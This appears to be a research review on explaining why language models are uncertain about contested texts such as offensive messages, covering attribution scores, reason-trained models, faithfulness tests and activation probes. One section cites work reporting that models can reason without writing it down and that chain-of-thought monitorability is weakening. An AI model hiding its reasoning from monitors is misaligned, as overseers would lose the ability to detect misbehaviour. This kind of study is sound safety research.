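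In an earlier example, the model gave "offensive" a probability of 0.55 for the real message and an average of 0.11 when "idiot" was replaced with plausible alternatives. If the model answers "offensive", the score of "idiot" is ln(0.55 / 0.11) = +1.61. If it answers "inoffensive", the score is ln(0.45 / 0.89) = −0.68. Both the sign and the size of the score depend on which answer the model gives, and for a contested message the two answers can be almost equally likely.

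The same ratio also measures how much knowing the answer changes the probability of the word. A score of +1.61 means that "idiot" becomes five times as probable once we know that the answer was "offensive", and a negative score means that the word becomes less probable.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven prompts and eight open models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Words that mark the structure of a prompt, such as "Sentence" and "Question", often got high scores. In one prompt, the scores indicated that "entence" would suit a small Llama model better than "age" as the second part of "Passage". Changing the word to "Passentence" produced a more coherent answer. The scores can therefore help repair prompts, but they can also reflect a prompt's format more than its content.

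On standard faithfulness tests, the score usually beat or came close to five other methods. But seven prompts are very few, and none of them involves judging a subjective text. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has to evaluate up to five million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements. Even then, the calculation requires probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, which users can easily get only from a model they run themselves.

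Shilpika and colleagues' entropy figures show how many other tokens could plausibly stand at each position of the prompt, not how uncertain the model is about the answer. To explain the uncertainty about a label, we could take the entropy for the real message and subtract the average entropy over the replacements. In the example, this gives 0.993 − 0.351 = +0.642 bits for "idiot". Shilpika and colleagues did not test this calculation.

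### Training a model to give reasons for disagreement

Word scores leave readers to work out why a word matters. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues instead trained models to give each text a label, a written reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The reason has to justify the label and name cues that might make people disagree.

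The datasets contain votes but no written reasons, so GPT-4o wrote reference reasons after seeing the majority label and the annotators' vote shares. Lu and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 in two phases. The first teaches the model to imitate the reference outputs by minimising

(C − 0.5 + ε) × L_label + α × (1 − C + ε) × L_reason + L_confidence

summed over the texts. C is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, and each L is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that part of the output. Both ε and α are 0.1. For a unanimous text, the label has a weight of 0.6 and the reason 0.01. For a three-to-two vote, the weights are 0.2 and 0.05. Contested texts therefore teach the model less about labels and more about reasons, while the confidence always has a weight of 1.

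In the second phase, the model writes several outputs for each text, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The total reward is the sum of two parts:

reward for the reason = [ (C − 0.5 + ε) × s_label + (1 − C + ε) × s_cue ] / (0.5 + 2ε)

reward for the confidence = 1 − gap between the model's implied vote shares and the real ones

GPT-4o-mini compares the generated reason with the reference and scores its justification (s_label) and its cues for disagreement (s_cue). Both scores are then scaled to between 0 and 1. The cue score makes up 71% of the first reward when annotators split three to two, but 14% when they are unanimous.

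One test tweet was "Why does the mayor look like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau." Three in five annotators found it offensive. The original Qwen3 labelled it normal with a confidence of 0.95, which implies that 5% of annotators would find it offensive. The trained model labelled it offensive with a confidence of 0.75. Its explanation was that "Soy" mocks the mayor's masculinity, although some readers might see black humour. The reward for confidence would be 0.45 for the original model's answer and 0.85 for the trained model's.

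The table shows the average gap between Qwen3's implied vote shares and the real ones:

| | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Trained on majority labels only | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Trained on labels, reasons and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

The full method was also slightly more accurate than training on majority labels. But adding reasons and confidence to ordinary training (the third row) produced over 80% of the method's average improvement in the gap, and the special weights and rewards produced the rest.

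*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* suggested that rewards for single correct answers make models worse at representing disagreement. In these experiments, such rewards hardly changed Qwen3's average gap, which was 0.219 before and 0.223 after. The offensive-language figures need checking, because some baseline results for Qwen3 and Llama are identical to four decimal places.

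### How much of the disagreement did the model learn?

Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 between Qwen3's implied shares and the annotators' votes on offensive language. This figure isn't comparable with the correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 in earlier sections, because it compares the predicted share for "offensive" with the real one. A model can achieve most of that correlation just by choosing the right label.

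*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) lists how the votes split on the same test set. By these counts, a program that always picked the majority label with the same confidence would reach a correlation of about 0.88. It would score higher than the trained model without distinguishing contested texts from clear ones.

The average gap is better evidence that the model's confidence varies usefully. If a classifier with the accuracy that Rair and colleagues report for BERT always had a confidence of 0.8, its gap would be about 0.21. The full method's gap is 0.16, and higher accuracy explains only a small part of the difference.

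The results were weaker on new tasks. After training on sentiment, the model's gap on sarcasm fell from 0.423 to 0.301, but the correlation barely changed (0.344 to 0.356). After training on sarcasm, the correlation on offensive language fell from 0.577 to 0.532, although the gap improved. What transfers may partly be lower confidence on every text, as with label smoothing.

GPT-4o was given the annotators' votes but not their reasons, so its cues for disagreement are informed guesses. Lu and colleagues checked 500 of these cues and found most plausible. But Jiang and colleagues found that when linguists guessed the causes of disagreement from sentence pairs alone, their guesses often differed from the annotators' own reasons. Training on GPT-4o's guesses therefore rewards a model for giving plausible reasons, which may differ from the annotators' own.

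Two raters found the trained model's reasons better. On a scale of 1 to 5, the score for acknowledging ambiguity and possible disagreement rose from 2.85 to 3.99, and for soundness from 2.78 to 3.73. These ratings measure how plausible the reasons are. None of the experiments tests whether the cues in a reason affected the confidence that followed it, and none includes a model trained to state a confidence without a reason.

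*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) avoids the guesswork by training on reasons that annotators wrote themselves. It generates a separate explanation for each annotator in an inference task and treats it as expressing that person's perspective. This seems a better way to represent why people disagree, but it still doesn't show why the model is unsure.

### A test of whether the named cues matter

If a reason is faithful, changing the cue it names should change the model's confidence more than changing another word. Suppose the model labels "love you, idiot" offensive with a confidence of 0.6 and blames the disagreement on "idiot". Replacing "idiot" with "silly" should then raise the confidence clearly, while replacing "love" with "adore" should have little effect. A full test could work like this:

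1. Record the model's reason and confidence for a few hundred contested texts, averaging over several attempts.
2. In each text, mark the named cue and a second word of the same type and similar length that the reason doesn't mention.
3. Ask a writer who doesn't know which word is the cue to replace each with a milder or more neutral word, producing two edited texts.
4. Run the model on both and compare the changes in confidence.

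If the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts, about 125 texts would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05. Choosing the second word by its uncertainty attribution instead would test for causes that the reason leaves out.

A second experiment would keep the text fixed and change the reason. Lu and colleagues' output format puts the reason before the confidence, so the reason can affect the confidence. We could replace the cue in the reason with an irrelevant one, or remove the sentence about disagreement. If an irrelevant cue lowers the confidence as much as the original did, the model is responding to the hedging and not to the cue. This is plausible, because the instructions recommend words such as "although" and "however".

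Giving the edited texts to new annotators would show whether the same words divide people. A cue could affect the model's uncertainty but not the annotators' disagreement, or the reverse.

### Do self-explanations reflect how a model decides?

Research on self-explanations gives some reason for optimism. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes/no questions about short profiles. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

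(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

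Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. Faithfulness rose with model size in the Qwen3 family but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

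This method would be a good way to test Lu and colleagues' reasons. A second model could predict, with and without the reason, which of two edits will change the confidence more. The existing results can't replace that test because they concern answers about profiles with a few fixed features, not confidence about free text.

Reasons that look more human may be less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their predictions by editing the input so that their own answer would change. Larger models did this more successfully. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made the edits smaller and closer to human evidence, but the edits then changed the models' answers less reliably. Training a model to match GPT-4o's reasons could also make its reasons less faithful.

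Statements about uncertainty need particular care. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that framing could change reports such as "I'm uncertain" while the model's functional state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Averaging over several attempts, as in the test above, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

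### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning written before an answer might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, since it can influence the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring such reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect misbehaviour, and warn that it may be fragile.

Newer evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

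These studies mainly concern catching harmful behaviour, but they also matter for contested texts. Judging a short message probably takes so little reasoning that a capable model could do it without writing any of it out. Written reasoning may also explain the label better than it explains the uncertainty, as Chen, Hu and colleagues' results for sentence pairs suggest. A reader could follow every step to "offensive" and still not know why the model gave "inoffensive" a probability of 40% instead of 5%.

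### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can study it directly instead of relying on what the model writes. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that predicts something from the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer).

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, trained linear probes on models' activations to predict how much people's answers to general-knowledge questions varied. The activations tracked human uncertainty better than the models' output probabilities did. If this also holds for offensive language, a model could contain information about disagreement that doesn't appear in its answers. They also found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made their output uncertainty less similar to people's.

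General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute for subjective texts, because people disagree on them mostly when they don't know the right answer. Moore and colleagues also used a much larger set of opinion questions, averaging 89 respondents per question, but only to study the models' outputs. Running the probes on those questions would be an obvious next step.

Several other studies looked for signs of ambiguity:

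- *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) compared clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical questions and found a direction in a model's activations that separates them.
- *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found that a few neurons carry much of the information needed to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and that this signal generalises across domains.

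These methods could help with texts that divide people because the wording is unclear but, like ShaQ's clarifications, they may miss differences of view.

A probe trained on annotators' votes might learn to predict disagreement from information about a text's topic or swear words, even if the model never uses that information to set its confidence. If changing the activations along the probe's direction also changed the model's confidence, that would be stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

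Another approach is to break activations into many learned features, usually with a network called a sparse autoencoder, and describe each feature in words. We could then check whether features for insults and affection are both active on "love you, idiot". The descriptions are often too vague for this. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features annotated by experts and found only 235 different descriptions. The most common one, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. If as many features were described as "insult", knowing that one of them was active would explain very little.

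Rair and colleagues examined the internal representations of a model trained on texts with annotator disagreement, though the model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa rather than a prompted one. They used Mapper, an algorithm that groups texts with similar representations and links groups that share texts. In about 98% of the resulting regions, at least 90% of the texts had the same predicted label, even for tweets with three-to-two votes. Only 31.5% of the regions for those tweets were as uniform in the annotators' majority label. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model represents texts as clear-cut even when people disagree about them.

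Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The model computes its label from the same representation that Mapper groups, so similar texts usually get the same predicted label. A region also counts as pure even if the model gives every text in it a probability of 0.51 for "offensive", so the purity figures describe the model's labels, not its confidence. Lu and colleagues also plotted their model's internal representations and found contested texts more often near the boundary between the labels, but they didn't test whether this affects the model's confidence. Published work on annotator disagreement seems to have used internal methods mostly to make maps like these, and much less to find out why a model is uncertain.

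### Do explanations help moderators and annotators?

Much of the evidence about users consists of ratings. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), annotators rated how well a model's explanations helped them understand why memes were hateful or harmless. On a scale of 0 to 4, the average was 2.2 for the proposed method and 1.6 for a simpler one. A score of 2 means a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. The raters also saw a human-written reference explanation, which moderators wouldn't have.

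Ratings don't show whether anyone makes better decisions. CLUE's user study came closer, but it measured how well students could predict the model's certainty. *HateXScore* (2026) suggests using the quality of a model's explanation to find unreliable labels in hate speech datasets. If a model gives a well-supported reason for a label that differs from the dataset's, a moderator may decide that the dataset's label is debatable. This could help reviewers choose which texts to review, as long as they remember that a model can give a convincing reason for a wrong label.

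A better decision is also hard to define when a text divides people. Researchers could ask moderators to estimate what share of a large, varied panel would find each message offensive, then compare the estimates with the panel's votes. They could randomly assign moderators to see the message alone, the message with the model's confidence, or the message with the confidence and a reason. If the reasons help, the third group's estimates should be closer to the panel's votes than the second group's. If the reasons mainly persuade, the third group's estimates will move towards the model's answer even when it is wrong.

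If five annotators read the same explanation before they label "love you, idiot", they may agree more because of the explanation. Their agreement would not then show that the message is any less contested. Anyone collecting votes to study disagreement should therefore collect them before showing an explanation.
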